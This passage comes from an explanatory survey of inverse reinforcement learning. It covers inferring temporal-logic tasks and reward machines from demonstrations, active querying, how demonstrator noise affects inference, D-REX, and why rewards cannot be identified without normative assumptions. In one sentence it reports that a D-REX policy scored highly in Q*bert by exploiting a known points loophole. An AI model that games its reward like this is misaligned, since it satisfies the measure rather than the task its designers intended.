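exp(V) / (exp(Q) + exp(V)) = 0.9.

The derivative is positive, so the action becomes less surprising if the alternatives lose value. The program therefore picks a trajectory that the automaton accepts, going straight from the water to the charger, and labels it a failure. The next automaton has to reject that trajectory, and the drying rule is one of the simplest ways to do so.

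The derivative is sometimes negative, typically when the demonstrator took an action that risked a bad outcome, such as a slip. The action looks more sensible if that outcome is less bad, so the program picks a trajectory that the automaton rejects, then labels it a success.

A provisional label can be wrong, so the program revises labels using simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. If a new label raises the energy by d, the program keeps it with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls from 101 to 1 over 100 rounds. The program therefore accepts a rise of 10 with 91% probability at first, but only about once in 22,000 at the end. Every ten rounds, it also returns to one of the best lists it has found.

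In one test, the program received two complete demonstrations and could return any automaton that reads tile colours. In the other, it received one unfinished demonstration and was told that the task included recharging and avoiding lava. The experimenters did not tell the program in either test whether the demonstrations were successful. They compared the method with a search through automata in order of size, and with a version of the method that chose the point of departure at random.

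The method found low-energy automata in far fewer rounds than either alternative. With one unfinished demonstration, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton. The differences in running time were smaller. With two demonstrations, the method took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for the search by size and 764 for the random version. With one demonstration, it took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for the search by size and 464 for the random version. These results come from a single grid, and the experimenters built both alternatives themselves as stand-ins for earlier methods.

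In both tests, the best automaton included the drying rule. It differed from the true task mainly in which trajectories it accepted after the robot had visited a particular tile. The layout and the 15-step limit made that tile effectively a dead end, so the demonstrations could not show what the task required afterwards. Many of the resulting trajectories could not be told apart, and many had the same energy, so a better search would not have broken these ties. Likewise, if a grid contains no lava, no demonstration on it can show that the robot should avoid lava.

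The method also assumes that no two actions available in a state have the same effect. If another action has the same effect as the demonstrator's last action, the program may treat it as a rejected alternative and label a copy of the successful demonstration as a failure. The proposed fix is to treat all actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

### Recovering a reward machine

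The same question arises for reward machines, which are automata that emit a numerical reward at each transition. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* what a learner can recover if it sees the demonstrator's states and actions, and a label for each state, but not the rewards or the machine's internal state. They call the internal states nodes to distinguish them from states of the environment.

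In the main example, an agent patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D on a 4-by-4 grid and earns a reward of 1 each time it completes the round. The machine has four nodes, one for each room the agent must visit next. The agent's policy depends on the current node, which the learner cannot see, so the learner can only relate actions to the labels the agent has passed. A prefix-tree policy does this by giving the probability of each action for every state and every possible sequence of labels so far. Its depth is the length of the longest label sequence it covers.

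Suppose the agent in room B heads for C after the labels A, B, but heads for D after A, B, C, B. Since it behaves differently in the same state, the two label sequences must have led to different nodes of the machine. The method collects all such pairs and passes them as constraints to a SAT solver, which searches for yes-or-no assignments that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The method first tries a machine with one node, then two, and so on until all the constraints can be satisfied. It then finds the rewards with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

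The inference works in only one direction, because two nodes can have the same policy. The learner can therefore recover the machine only up to what Shehab and colleagues call policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if an entropy-regularised demonstrator's optimal policies for them produce the same prefix-tree policy.

A prefix-tree policy has unlimited depth, but Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner only needs it to a depth of

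(number of environment states) × (maximum number of nodes)².

In the proof, the environment, the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side. The formula gives the maximum number of combinations of their states. A history longer than this must repeat some combination, and removing the steps between the two occurrences doesn't change the states all three end in. So if a long history could show that a candidate is wrong, a shorter one could too.

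For the patrol task, this depth is 16 × 4² = 256, but in practice a depth of 6 was enough. The solver found six machines, which were all the true machine with its three non-starting nodes named in different orders. Shehab and colleagues used a depth of 9 for a smaller grid with a hallway between the rooms, where the agent had to pass more labels before reaching the last node.

In another task, a robot had to stack blocks in one configuration and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. Success gave a reward of 1 at every step forever. Entering the forbidden configuration gave 0.2 once and then nothing, with no way out. After either ending, the robot's actions no longer affected its rewards, so it moved at random, and a learner watching it from then on could not tell success from failure. The true machine had four nodes, but the solver found a three-node machine that explained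 the policy equally well. When allowed four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions at the same depth.

A machine with three nodes can work because rewards can move between steps, as in potential shaping. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth the same as a single reward of 100 on arrival. A machine can therefore give the 100 on arrival and use one node for both endings.

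With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner has to estimate the policy, and some apparent differences in behaviour are due to chance. Shehab and colleagues count a pair of histories as evidence only if the difference is large enough for the amount of data. Each counted pair becomes a constraint, and the solver may violate some constraints if it cannot satisfy them all. In a test with a million trajectories, a robot arm had to touch three targets in order. Depending on the threshold, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs were wrong. A solver that had to satisfy every constraint found no machine, while the tolerant version found two. The same two remained when they used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs, so the ambiguity did not come from those errors.

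They also applied the method to 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a dark maze with a water port. It returned a machine with two nodes, which matches earlier descriptions of mice that first go for the water and then explore or return home. However, the experimenters had set the limit at two nodes, so the result does not show whether the mice kept track of anything else.

### Asking for longer histories

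A full prefix-tree policy quickly becomes too large to store, since the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The problem is worse if the learner does not know the labels and has to work out which grid cells belong to the same room, as in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026). On the patrol grid, a complete record to depth 9 contained 382,000 trajectories and 414 million pairs of histories that led to different behaviour. The pairs alone took up about 25 gigabytes.

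Their active method starts with a complete record to a small depth and finds candidate machines that fit it. It then samples these candidates and looks for pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same state, where both histories lead to the same node in half of the sampled machines and to different nodes in the other half. For up to 250 pairs, it asks how the demonstrator would act after each history. It then updates the candidates, makes the histories one step longer and repeats. It stops when the remaining candidates differ only in the names of their nodes and labels.

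If the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories, the learner can eliminate every candidate that puts them in the same node. If the demonstrator acts the same way, the learner eliminates nothing, because different nodes can share a policy. So even when exactly half the candidates put the histories in the same node, observing the demonstrator may not halve the list.

The theorem about sufficient depth still holds when the labels are unknown, but it applies to the complete record. Shehab and colleagues do not prove that their selected questions will always narrow the list as far as the complete record would. The evidence that they do comes from experiments.

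In the patrol task, the search started from 1,152 candidates at depth 6. When it chose its questions using samples of 200 candidates, 29 of 30 trials had reached the correct answer by depth 13, compared with 25 of 30 for samples of 100. A learner that asked about random pairs still had 378 candidates on average. In a second task, a robot carried items between two locations while avoiding a danger zone. With samples of 100, all 15 trials succeeded by depth 12, whereas random questions had not narrowed the list effectively by depth 20.

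The active method stored its pairs in 0.15 gigabytes and took about 59 minutes on average, compared with two hours for the complete record. It spent 39 of those minutes on the initial depth-6 problem.

The method requires exact action probabilities after a chosen history. With a human demonstrator, a learner would have to estimate them by recreating that history many times. All the questions concern the same environment, so they help the learner reach the limit set by policy equivalence more efficiently but cannot take it further. In a task like block stacking, the remaining candidate machines may always differ by more than their names, and Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping once all the candidates are policy-equivalent.

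### Asking about single trajectories

Roy and Huang's learner queries a teacher about whether particular trajectories are acceptable. It starts with a few labelled trajectories and lists all temporal-logic formulas up to a certain size that agree with them. It takes the smallest as its current hypothesis and compares it with another formula from the list by searching for a trajectory that satisfies one and violates the other. The teacher's label for that trajectory eliminates one of the two formulas, and often many others. If no such trajectory exists, the learner keeps its hypothesis and discards the other formula without a query.

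In one example, the teacher wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another. The learner's current hypothesis is that a delivery must eventually follow every pickup, and a rival hypothesis adds that no other pickup may come in between. The learner asks about the sequence pickup, pickup, delivery. The teacher rejects it, which eliminates the current hypothesis.

On the original panel, the demonstration green, white, blue satisfies all three candidate rules, but the learner can identify the correct one with at most two questions. It could first ask about blue, green, white, which breaks only "green, later blue". If the teacher rejects that sequence, "green, later blue" is the only rule left. If the teacher accepts it, the learner can ask about three white presses, which satisfy "never red" but not "green at least once".

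Roy and Huang prove that this holds in general. If the true formula is on the list and the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, it finds a formula equivalent to the true one after at most n − 1 questions, where n is the number of distinguishable groups of formulas. If the learner may ask only about feasible trajectories, formulas that agree on all of those trajectories count as one group, and the formula it finds is equivalent to the true one relative to the environment.

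They tested the method on 36 formulas, with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. Each run began with ten random labelled trajectories. For 20 of the formulas, the learner could ask about any sequence of events. It found an equivalent formula in all 100 runs, after an average of 6.2 further questions. For the other 16, it could only ask about trajectories that were possible in one of four environments, such as Taxi. It succeeded in all 80 runs, after an average of 2.5 further questions.

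The learner needed fewer questions in the environments partly because there was less to learn. When it compared rival formulas in order of size, it discarded about 310 per run because no feasible trajectory could separate them from the hypothesis. Without an environment, it discarded about 14. Only 30 of the 80 runs returned the true formula, and the other 50 returned a formula that agreed with it on every feasible trajectory.

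A learner that stops early can miss the answer. One variant compared its hypothesis only with the three highest-ranked rivals and stopped if none led to a question. In the environments tested, it found an equivalent formula in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals.

Random tests rarely revealed these failures. If a formula agrees with the teacher on P random trajectories, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For 60 trajectories and 95% confidence, this bound is 5%. Across all the rankings, the variant that stopped early returned 135 wrong formulas in the environments. Sixty random tests exposed 3 of them, and 300 tests exposed 21. The wrong formulas that passed disagreed with the true one on at most about 0.2% of random trajectories. At that rate, 300 tests have a 55% chance of finding no disagreement. A search for a distinguishing trajectory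 avoids this problem because it looks for the rare disagreement directly.

The main drawback is the computation required. For the largest targets, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas and took about 8 seconds per run. In a trial that allowed formulas one symbol larger, it generated 31 million, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The experiments also assumed the size of the true formula was known to within one symbol.

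The teacher can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". When the learner used correct hints to restrict its list of candidates, the number of questions fell by up to 16%. But when it used incorrect hints to restrict the list, it found an equivalent formula in only 43 of the 80 runs in the environments. Incorrect hints never prevented success when the learner used them only to reorder the candidates.

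*L*LM* (2024) combines demonstrations and labelled examples with a written description of the task, and asks a language model simple questions. The learned specification is guaranteed to agree with the labelled examples. Performance improved when the language model was asked more questions and when it could answer "unsure".

### Moving to a new environment

Two formulas that describe the same set of trajectories are interchangeable in every environment, but specifications that are equivalent only in one environment can stop being equivalent in a new one that allows additional trajectories.

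Suppose the true task on the panel is "green at least once, and never red", and the learner sees only demonstrations on the panel without a red button. Each of the two rules takes four bits in the coding scheme used earlier, so a prior that favours short descriptions makes the true specification 16 times less probable than "green at least once" alone, and the demonstrations never change that ratio. If an engineer puts the red button back and an agent chooses at random among the 37 sequences that satisfy the learned rule, it will press red in 18 of them, or 49% of the time. Since the prior penalises every clause that has no effect on the demonstrations, the learner is especially likely to omit bans on actions the demonstrator had no opportunity to take.

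Demonstrations with the red button present can correct this. If the demonstrator always succeeds, each demonstration that avoids red is 37/19 times as probable under the longer specification. Five such demonstrations multiply its odds by 28, enough to outweigh the prior. A new environment helps only if the remaining candidates predict different behaviour in it, so moving the green button would not help.

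Two rules that rarely disagreed in the old environment can disagree often in the new one. If someone moves the charger next to the lava in the far corner, "recharge" and "recharge and avoid lava" will lead to different routes on most trips. A random test in the old environment would have shown little sign of this, because it measures only how often the two rules disagree there.

Reward machines can also fail in this way. If an environment never produces a certain sequence of labels, the corresponding transitions can lead to any node without affecting the demonstrator's policy. The solver then sets those transitions arbitrarily, and an agent that follows the machine in another environment where the sequence does occur may lose track of the task.

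Changing the discount factor is enough to distinguish the block-stacking machines. At a discount factor of 0.1, success one step later than the forbidden configuration is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.11, under the true machine, so an agent with that machine would prefer the immediate reward of 0.2. An agent that receives 100 on reaching success would still choose success.

An engineer who has a model of the new environment can look for such problems before moving an agent there. Roy and Huang's search can check whether formulas that were indistinguishable in the old environment differ on any feasible trajectory in the new one. If it finds such a trajectory, a person can label it before the agent has to act. If a complete search finds none, the agent can use any of these formulas, though the true task might still be a formula too large for the list.

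## How much demonstrator noise helps or harms inference

A demonstrator's actions reveal nothing about its reward when its rationality coefficient, k, is zero. If the demonstrator never errs, they reveal which action is best but not by how much. Between these extremes, the demonstrator makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, so the frequency of each mistake reveals how much worse that action is than the best one.

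Suppose a commuter with k = 1 takes the motorway on 70% of evenings, the side streets on 25% and the bus on 5%. The motorway is then worth ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03 more than the side streets and ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64 more than the bus.

### How much one choice reveals

Consider a demonstrator who repeatedly chooses between two options whose rewards differ by d. It picks the better one with probability

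p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × d)).

The learner knows k and estimates d from the share of n choices that go to the better option. That share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in d changes p by k × p(1 − p) times as much, so the standard error of the estimate of d is

√(p(1 − p)/n) / (k × p(1 − p)) = 1 / √(n × k² p(1 − p)).

The Fisher information, k² p(1 − p), measures how much each choice adds to the precision of the estimate. The table gives its value when the true difference is 1.

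| Rationality coefficient | Probability of a mistake | Fisher information per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 22,000 |

Raising k has two opposite effects. The demonstrator responds more strongly to the difference in reward, which increases the factor k², but it also makes fewer mistakes, which reduces p(1 − p). The information peaks at k = 2.4, where the demonstrator errs about 8% of the time. (The last figure in the table is only a guide, because 22,000 choices at k = 10 contain one mistake on average.)

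A demonstrator is most informative when k × d is 2.4, where k is its coefficient and d is the difference between the options, so no single demonstrator is ideal for every comparison. For a difference of 0.1, the best coefficient is 24. A demonstrator with k = 2.4 picks an option that is worse by 1 about 8% of the time, but an option that is worse by 4 only about once in 15,000 choices.

Noise helps only if the learner needs to know how much better one option is than the other. If the learner already knows that the rewards differ by 1 and wants to know which option is better, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen option by exp(k), where k is the demonstrator's rationality. This factor grows from 2.7 at k = 1 to 22,000 at k = 10, so a more rational demonstrator is always more informative about which option is better.

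Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, construct a case in which the size of a reward matters. One action earns an unknown positive reward θ and the other earns −1, so a rational agent takes the first action whatever θ is. The environment then changes so that the first action earns 0, and the second earns θ with some probability and −1 otherwise. If that probability is 2/7, the second action is better only when θ is above 2.5. A learner that watched a rational agent in the original environment can infer only that θ is positive, so it cannot determine which action is better in the new one.

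A Boltzmann-rational agent in the original environment would have revealed θ, because each value of θ produces a different frequency of mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove a similar result for a single state with two actions. In their example, the rational policy provides no information about the reward, while the Boltzmann-rational policy determines it completely. But their proof assumes the learner knows the policy exactly. If the options are worth θ and 0 and k is 1, a learner would need tens of thousands of choices to tell θ = 9 from θ = 10.

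The calculation extends to rewards that are weighted sums of several features, such as travel time and cost. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) gives the Fisher information about the weights as k² times the covariance of the features across the demonstrator's choices. For two options that differ by 1 in a single feature, this covariance is p(1 − p). If every available route costs the same, the covariance for cost is zero, and the choices provide no information about how much the commuter cares about money.

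A learner that can influence the available options can make the demonstrator more informative. Bergerault and colleagues study repeated games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, as when a ranger plans patrols and a poacher reacts to them. Their algorithm picks the patrols whose responses should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the poacher's reward. They prove that the ranger's loss from using the estimated reward shrinks as 1/√K after K responses, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in general. In simulations with 50 random seeds, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including some that observed the poacher's response to an equilibrium patrol.

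### Rare mistakes need large samples

A learner can't estimate how often a demonstrator makes a mistake until it sees one. With k = 10 and a difference of 1, a learner that watches 1,000 choices has a 96% chance of seeing no mistakes. An infinite difference fits such data best. The learner can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a mistake is below 0.003, so the difference is above 0.58. After 10,000 choices without a mistake, this lower limit rises only to 0.81, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of choices.

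The same problem limits guarantees for larger tasks. Bergerault and colleagues note that earlier error bounds for games grow with the inverse of the smallest action probability. If rewards lie between -S and S, the best and worst actions can differ by 2S, so this inverse can reach roughly the number of actions times exp(2kS). Raising k × S from 1 to 5 multiplies the exponential factor by about 3,000. Their own guarantee requires a warm-up sample that also grows exponentially with k × S. Their algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but the guarantee does not cover those runs.

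These sample sizes are consistent with the 1/n error rate of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose measure gives little weight to errors that barely affect the fit. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate when the environment is deterministic and the behavioural model is correct. In the two-option example, the squared error weighted by the Fisher information is about 1/n for every k above zero, while the unweighted squared error is 2.3/n for k = 2.4 and 220/n for k = 10.

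Some demonstrators choose inferior options because they are still learning which option is best. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) studies this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. A demonstrator that quickly abandons inferior options loses less but leaves the learner fewer trials for estimating those options' payoffs. The paper derives optimal estimation procedures for demonstrators that lose little compared with always choosing the best option. It leaves open the case of demonstrators that also randomise, as people do.

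### When the coefficient is unknown

All these calculations assume that the learner knows k. Otherwise the choices determine only the product k × d, so a demonstrator who errs 27% of the time may have k = 1 and d = 1, or k = 0.1 and d = 10.

Larger rewards make a demonstrator look more rational. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a demonstrator with a rationality coefficient of 100 behaved more like an optimal agent when two goals were each worth 4 than when each was worth 1. A learner can use this effect to estimate the size of the rewards if it knows the coefficient. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish larger rewards from greater rationality.

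The lost scale often makes no difference, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even in a new environment. But it matters when someone adds the learned reward to a quantity with its own scale, such as a cost in money or another person's reward. Suppose two commuters share a car. The first prefers the motorway with k × d = 2.4, and the second prefers the side streets with k × d = 1. Their choices fit the following two cases equally well. If k is 1 for both commuters, the motorway gives the higher total reward. If k is 4 for the first commuter and 1 for the second, d is only 0.6 for the first commuter, and the side streets give the higher total.

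A known price can supply a scale. Suppose the log-odds of a commuter taking the motorway are 0.85 when it is free and 0.35 with a one-euro toll. One euro changes the log-odds by 0.5, so the motorway's advantage is worth 0.85/0.5, or 1.70 euros. The unknown coefficient cancels, provided it is the same on days with and without the toll.

### Biases that make behaviour more informative

Systematic errors can be informative too. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann-rational choice, by changing parts of the Bellman recursion. For example, an optimist overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead. They gave the learner the exact type and degree of irrationality, and it calculated the exact posterior over rewards.

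The experiments used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Success was measured by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward, so lower is better.

With enough data, seven of the eight irrationalities had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than rational behaviour. The exception was a model of people who weigh gains and losses differently. The advantage grew with longer trajectories. At 30 steps, optimism did best, followed by a tendency to treat an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann-rational choice with a coefficient of 10.

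This comparison used the best setting of each irrationality, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. It therefore shows that some biases can help inference but gives no reason to expect that a typical person's biases will.

A bias helps inference when it makes behaviour depend on the reward in situations where rational behaviour does not. In a grid with a hole, a rational agent in certain cells moves away from the hole regardless of which of two goals is worth more. An optimistic agent in the same cells risks the hole and heads for the more valuable goal, so an observer can tell which goal it is.

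The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The four possible rewards differed in how much weight they gave to keeping a target speed. If the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between the other cars under all four rewards. If it planned only three or five steps ahead and gave enough weight to speed, it overtook the front car by going off the road.

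| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A learner that assigned equal probability to the four rewards would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the driver with the longest horizon therefore gave the learner almost no information about the reward, while watching the one with the shortest horizon was about as informative as narrowing four equally likely rewards to two. Short horizons help for much the same reason that a second discount factor does.

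Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act myopically when they demonstrate a task, but did not test this with real people. The learner would also need a good model of the bias, since inference with a wrong noise model can give worse results than having no demonstrations.

### Adding noise on purpose

A learner can also add known amounts of noise itself. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then runs this policy at several noise levels, replacing each action with a uniformly random one with probability ε, and ranks the resulting trajectories from most to least noisy.

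D-REX then trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that less noisy trajectories have higher totals. If two trajectories have predicted totals R₁ and R₂, the network's predicted probability that the first is better is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

and training raises this probability when the first trajectory has less noise. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy on the learned reward. This policy can outperform the demonstrator, because the reward can also rank trajectories that are better than any the demonstrator produced.

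The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than random actions and that adding more noise to the policy copied from the demonstrator makes it perform worse. Brown and colleagues checked the second assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. On average, the true score fell almost steadily as they added noise, until it reached the level of random play.

The panel with four buttons illustrates the assumption's limits. If a demonstrator presses at random, its copy does too, and adding noise changes nothing, so the ranking is meaningless. If a demonstrator wants green but habitually presses red first and then green twice, adding noise makes both colours rarer. Because noise injection assigns higher reward to whatever the demonstrator does more often than chance, the learned reward will rank red above blue and white, although the demonstrator gains nothing from pressing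 red.

Rankings are useful because each comparison rules out some rewards. In an idealised case where every random comparison halves the volume of possible reward weights, seven comparisons remove more than 99% of it. Comparisons between noisy copies of one policy are less varied than random ones. Brown and colleagues describe noise injection as a heuristic.

In the main experiment, D-REX learned from one demonstration for each robot and ten for each game, and ranked 100 noisy trajectories per task. The final policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 94.7 in Breakout, compared with 59 for the best demonstration, and 7,220 in Beam Rider, compared with 2,216. In Pong, it scored −9.5, while the demonstrations averaged 3.7. In Q\*bert, it scored about 22,500, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, by using a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

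These scores are probably too favourable, because Brown and colleagues trained each policy with three random seeds and reported the one with the best true score. A learner that does not know the true reward could not choose the best seed this way. For the one-legged Hopper robot, the best seed averaged 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574, so even the best seed's performance varied greatly between attempts.

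Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) question how much rankings reveal about the reward itself. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, they point out that the theory behind D-REX guarantees better performance under certain conditions but does not guarantee recovering the rewards under which the best policy is optimal. They construct datasets on which a ranking method keeps a fixed error even though the demonstrations contain almost enough information to remove it. They also left the ranking method out of their main grid experiment because it did worse than both methods they reported. These results concern rankings of different demonstrators, so they do not directly test rankings made by adding noise to one policy.

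### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

A learner with several demonstrators can avoid modelling how each one makes mistakes if it knows roughly how good they are. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider an optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and several amateurs. The learner knows an upper bound on how far each weaker demonstrator's expected total reward falls below the optimum.

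Suppose the optimal demonstrator chooses action A in some state, a weaker one chooses action B, and both behave identically afterwards. The optimal demonstrator's choice shows that A is at least as good as B. If the weaker demonstrator is known to fall short of the optimal one by at most 0.2, then A is at most 0.2 better. Without the weaker demonstrator, only the largest allowed reward would limit how much better A could be. A weaker demonstrator adds no such limit where it acts the same as the optimal one, or where its bound is so loose that every reward satisfies it.

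Kim and colleagues remove the need for an optimal demonstrator. For each demonstrator, they keep every reward function that satisfies

best possible return − demonstrator's return ≤ ε,

where ε is the demonstrator's declared bound. Returns are discounted averages per step, and rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs of states and actions, which fixes the scale. The feasible set consists of the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. A new demonstrator adds a condition and never removes one, so the set can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow.

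For example, suppose one commuter always takes the motorway and is at most 0.1 below the best possible return, and another always takes the side streets and is at most 0.3 below it. The first commuter rules out rewards under which the side streets are more than 0.1 better than the motorway, and the second rules out rewards under which the motorway is more than 0.3 better than the side streets. A reward of 0.5 for each road and 0 for the bus is still possible. If a third commuter always takes the bus and is at most 0.2 below the best return, that reward is ruled out too, because it puts the bus 0.5 below the roads.

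This is an instance of a general result. Suppose the earlier demonstrators have used Z different state-action pairs, and a newcomer spends a share α of its time on new pairs. A reward divided equally among the old pairs makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal but leaves the newcomer α/Z short of optimal. If the bound on the newcomer's suboptimality is smaller than α/Z, the set of compatible rewards must shrink. This condition is hard to meet when Z is large, and Kim and colleagues also give an exact condition that covers cases it misses.

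Kim and colleagues measure how much the learner has recovered by how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. One theorem limits this loss if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small bound. Another requires no near-optimal demonstrator, but for every misleading reward there must be a demonstrator whose condition rules it out. The bounds must also be nearly exact, because a loose bound lets misleading rewards through and an overly tight one may exclude the true reward. Because the reward's scale is lost, a bound of 0.1 means nothing until the learner fixes the units. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance.

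The set always contains a reward that is the same everywhere. To avoid rewards like this, the method selects the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a policy known to be worse, such as one that acts randomly.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. They compared it with a maximum-entropy learner that treated the demonstrators as noisy but rational, and measured how much the truly optimal policy lost under the learned reward. In one test, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible set, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. In another test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The loss then fell from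 0.428 to 0.002 with the feasible set and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

The maximum-entropy learner was at a disadvantage because its model did not represent the ignorance that caused the demonstrators' mistakes. The measure is also incomplete, since a constant reward would have zero loss. The result therefore depends on the selection rule as well as the set.

They also adapted the method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. They then tested whether the learned model scored a fully correct answer above one with at most one error. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy learner averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing, because it learned to favour the errors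 that most of the demonstrators made.

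## What happens when the noise model is wrong

The maximum-entropy learner in the tool-use test failed because it had the wrong behavioural model. To correct that model by inferring the demonstrator's biases along with its reward, the learner would need information beyond the demonstrator's behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

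### Planners and opposite rewards

They define a "planner" as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and errors. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the learner already knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy perfectly. A planner and a reward function fit if the planner turns that reward function into the demonstrator's policy.

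If nothing restricts the planner, every reward function fits the observed behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. Suppose someone loses every game of chess. They may want nothing and move by reflex. They may want to make exactly the moves they make, with a reward of 1 for each of those moves and 0 for any other. Or they may hate those moves, with a reward of −1 for each, and always pick the worst one. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs of planner and reward degenerate.

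More sensible explanations can also be reversed without changing the behaviour they predict, if every reward changes sign and the planner changes the signs back before it plans. For example, a commuter who takes the motorway on 70% of evenings may value it at 0.85 more than the side streets and have a rationality coefficient of 1, or value it at 0.85 less and have a coefficient of −1, which means usually choosing the worse route. Observing behaviour in a second environment can reveal potential shaping but not this reversal, because both combinations of reward and planner produce the same behaviour in every environment.

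An agent that acts on such an inference can lose a lot. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy the agent follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if there are two actions and rewards range from −1 to 1, an agent that picks the wrong action can lose up to 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1, the lowest any policy can achieve.

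### Why simplicity does not settle it

When too many hypotheses fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and its reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both. A program that produces any fitting pair needs only one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, to produce the policy. A few further instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair. The mirror image of a pair adds only two minus signs to the program.

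Even a slight difference in length can matter. Under a prior that halves with every bit, ten extra bits make a pair 1,024 times less probable, so a simplicity prior could favour a reward over its opposite. But the size and direction of the difference depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the intended pair is the shortest of all in some languages, but someone would already have to know the intended pair to choose such a language on purpose.

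They also conjecture that the pair people would regard as correct is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the demonstrator is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such details and specify what counts as a mistake, though views on that differ between cultures and even change within one person. This part of the argument is qualitative, but the problem of opposite rewards does not depend on it.

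Other measures of simplicity do not help much. The degenerate pairs are fast as well as short, so counting a program's running time along with its length does not exclude them. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but still allows mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere. It also cannot exclude a pair's mirror image, because reversing the signs of both planner and reward barely changes their relative complexity.

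### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that are impossible to derive from observation. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes.

A positive rationality coefficient is one such assumption. It rules out the commuter who prefers the side streets but usually picks the wrong road. The commuter could still be taking the motorway from habit, because habit can produce the same 70%.

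With other data, a weaker assumption can be enough. In the earlier toll example, a one-euro charge made the commuter less likely to take the motorway. The mirror image, a commuter who enjoys paying tolls and plans badly, also fits this change. If the learner assumes that people would rather keep a euro than lose it, it can rule out the mirror image and again use the toll to set the scale. The learner must also assume that the commuter weighs money and travel time with the same planner, because someone who is careful with money and careless with time would mislead it.

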